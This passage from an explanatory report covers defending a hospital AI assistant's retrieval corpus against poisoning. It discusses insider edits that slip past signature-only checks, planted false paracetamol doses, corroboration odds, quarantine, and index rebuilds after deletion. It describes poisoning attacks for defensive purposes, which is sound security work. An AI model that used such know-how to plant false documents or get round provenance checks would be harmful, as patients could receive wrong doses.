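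The calculation also assumes that no attack matches a change record. If half of the attackers were insiders who could file a convincing ticket, the share would fall to 1 in 73, and the hospital would mistake the alerts those insiders caused for routine updates and close them. People who can edit the corpus should therefore not be able to approve their own change records.

### Signatures and independent documents

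A publisher can sign a document digitally by using a secret key to compute a code from its text. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed the document and that nobody has altered it since. In RAGShield, the signature covers a hash of the text, the name of the source and the time.

A valid signature shows who vouched for a document, but the document may still be false. Patil tested a version of RAGShield that relied only on signatures. It stopped every attack from outsiders, including those with forged signatures. Attacks by insiders with a valid signing key succeeded 8.0% of the time, the same rate as with no defence.

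The full system also compared new documents with trusted ones. This stopped those insider attacks but missed the edits to existing documents described earlier, which let insiders succeed 17.5% of the time. Besides recording a hash of every document, Patil proposes checking the corpus regularly against official sources and requiring a new signature after any edit. An insider with a signing key could still sign the edited version, so high-stakes documents should require two people's signatures.

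According to Patil, the US Government Publishing Office signs Federal Register documents, but most other government documents have no signing system. For unsigned documents, RAGShield's design includes weaker checks, such as confirming that a document came from an official web address or comparing it with several official sources.

Independent official documents help the investigator tell a real policy change from an attack, because a real change usually appears in more than one place. The 2025 change to the American tax deduction, for example, appeared both in the law and on the tax agency's website. An attacker who can edit the hospital's corpus can rarely edit both the law and the website. The investigator has to fetch the documents directly from their publishers, because an attacker can also plant supporting documents in the corpus. Several pages that copy one press release count as a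 single source.

Finding a second source is much stronger evidence than failing to find one. Suppose the odds of an attack start at 1:500, and that within a week a second official publication confirms 90% of genuine changes and seems to confirm 1% of false ones. Finding a second source that week lowers the odds to 1:45,000, while finding none raises them to about 1:50. On the first day, when perhaps 20% of genuine changes have a second source, finding none raises the odds from 1:500 to only about 1:400. These rates are invented, but publication delays will always make an early search less informative.

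The hospital's own rules may not be published anywhere else, so the investigator can check them by calling the committee's secretary, using a number from the staff directory and not one printed in the suspicious document. None of this evidence settles a medical dispute such as the one over the CDC's page on vaccines and autism, because that page would have passed any check of its source.

### What users see during the investigation

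While the cause is unknown, the assistant can give the new answer, return to the last approved one, or withhold an answer and refer nurses to the duty pharmacist. The assistant should immediately stop giving any answer outside the plausible range, such as 8 g. The choice is harder when the new answer is plausible, because it may be correct.

Holding back a true update has a cost. If the committee has lowered the limit to 3 g for safety reasons, nurses who still see 4 g may give some patients too much. Suppose the replay has ruled out noise and the model, and no record explains the change. With the hospital's figures, such alerts come from attacks and unrecorded updates in a ratio of 0.2 to 5, or 1 to 25. If an hour of showing a planted answer does harm $h_p$ and an hour of showing an outdated one does harm $h_o$, returning to the old answer does less expected harm when

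$$0.2\,h_p > 5\,h_o, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad h_p > 25\,h_o.$$

A planted overdose could easily meet that condition, but a wrong pharmacy opening time would not. For drug doses, it will often be safest to show the lower of the two limits until a pharmacist confirms the right one. Withholding the answer avoids showing a false figure but may delay treatment.

Better records also reduce how long answers stay outdated. If every unexplained update is held for one day, five unrecorded updates a year cause five days of outdated answers. Without records, 100 updates would cause 100 such days, spread across the monitored questions.

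Replacing only the monitored answer is not enough, because the same passage may affect answers to other questions about paracetamol. The operator should quarantine a suspicious passage by keeping a copy as evidence but excluding it from search. Elastic recommends stronger measures after an unauthorised change: suspend the affected corpus and data source, return the corpus to a known good state, and disable or replace any credentials that may be compromised. These measures make sense when an attacker may still have access, but restoring an old copy can also undo genuine updates. If the hospital's last good copy is a month old, restoring it would undo about eight such updates to monitored answers, along with any to other answers.

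### Removing the poison and approving a new baseline

Deleting a false document from the library may not remove it from the system. The retriever searches an index, which may still hold passages from the document, and copies may remain in caches and backups.

Eric (2026) demonstrated this with an invented refund policy in *資料投毒與知識庫污染* ("Data Poisoning and Knowledge Base Contamination"), a post on a Taiwanese technology site. The approved version allowed refunds within 30 days, and an unapproved edit changed that to 180. Eric made 20 runs, five at each of four stages: before the false version entered the search corpus, after it entered, after Eric revoked it, and after Eric rebuilt the corpus. All five runs between the revocation and the rebuild still fetched the 180-day text and passed it to the model, but none did after the rebuild.

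The test was small, and Eric designed the search corpus to update only when rebuilt, so the test does not show how often deleted text is still fetched in real systems. It does show why the operator has to check what the retriever fetches after a deletion, as well as whether the document is gone from the library. Eric's checklist requires the operator to revoke the source, mark everything derived from it as invalid, rebuild or replace the live corpus, confirm that fixed queries no longer fetch the old text, and check that caches and backup copies reflect the changes.

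The hospital can use its monitored questions to confirm this. It should ask the paracetamol question in every wording and check that the answer is 4 g again and that the planted passage is no longer fetched. The answer alone isn't enough, because the passage could still be there and the model could have happened to ignore it.

The investigator should also examine everything else from the same account or source. An attacker who planted a false paracetamol dose may also have planted one for a drug the monitor does not cover. If the investigator has confirmed an attack, RAGOrigin can help find other documents aimed at the paracetamol question, but it needs a known wrong answer for each additional question it investigates.

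The cause of the alert determines what happens to the baseline. After an attack or a noise alert, the old baseline stays in place. If a new model caused the change, the operator has to restore the correct answer by fixing the prompt or returning to the old model, then recheck the other baselines against the model now in use. After a legitimate update, a named person other than the document's editor approves the new answer. The new baseline must include a fresh copy of the passages and settings that produced the approved answer, because the next investigation will replay them.

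Some alerts will remain unexplained. In these cases, the operator should keep the old baseline, even though the monitor will continue to report the difference. Approving the new answer just to stop the alerts could make a planted dose the standard for judging later answers.
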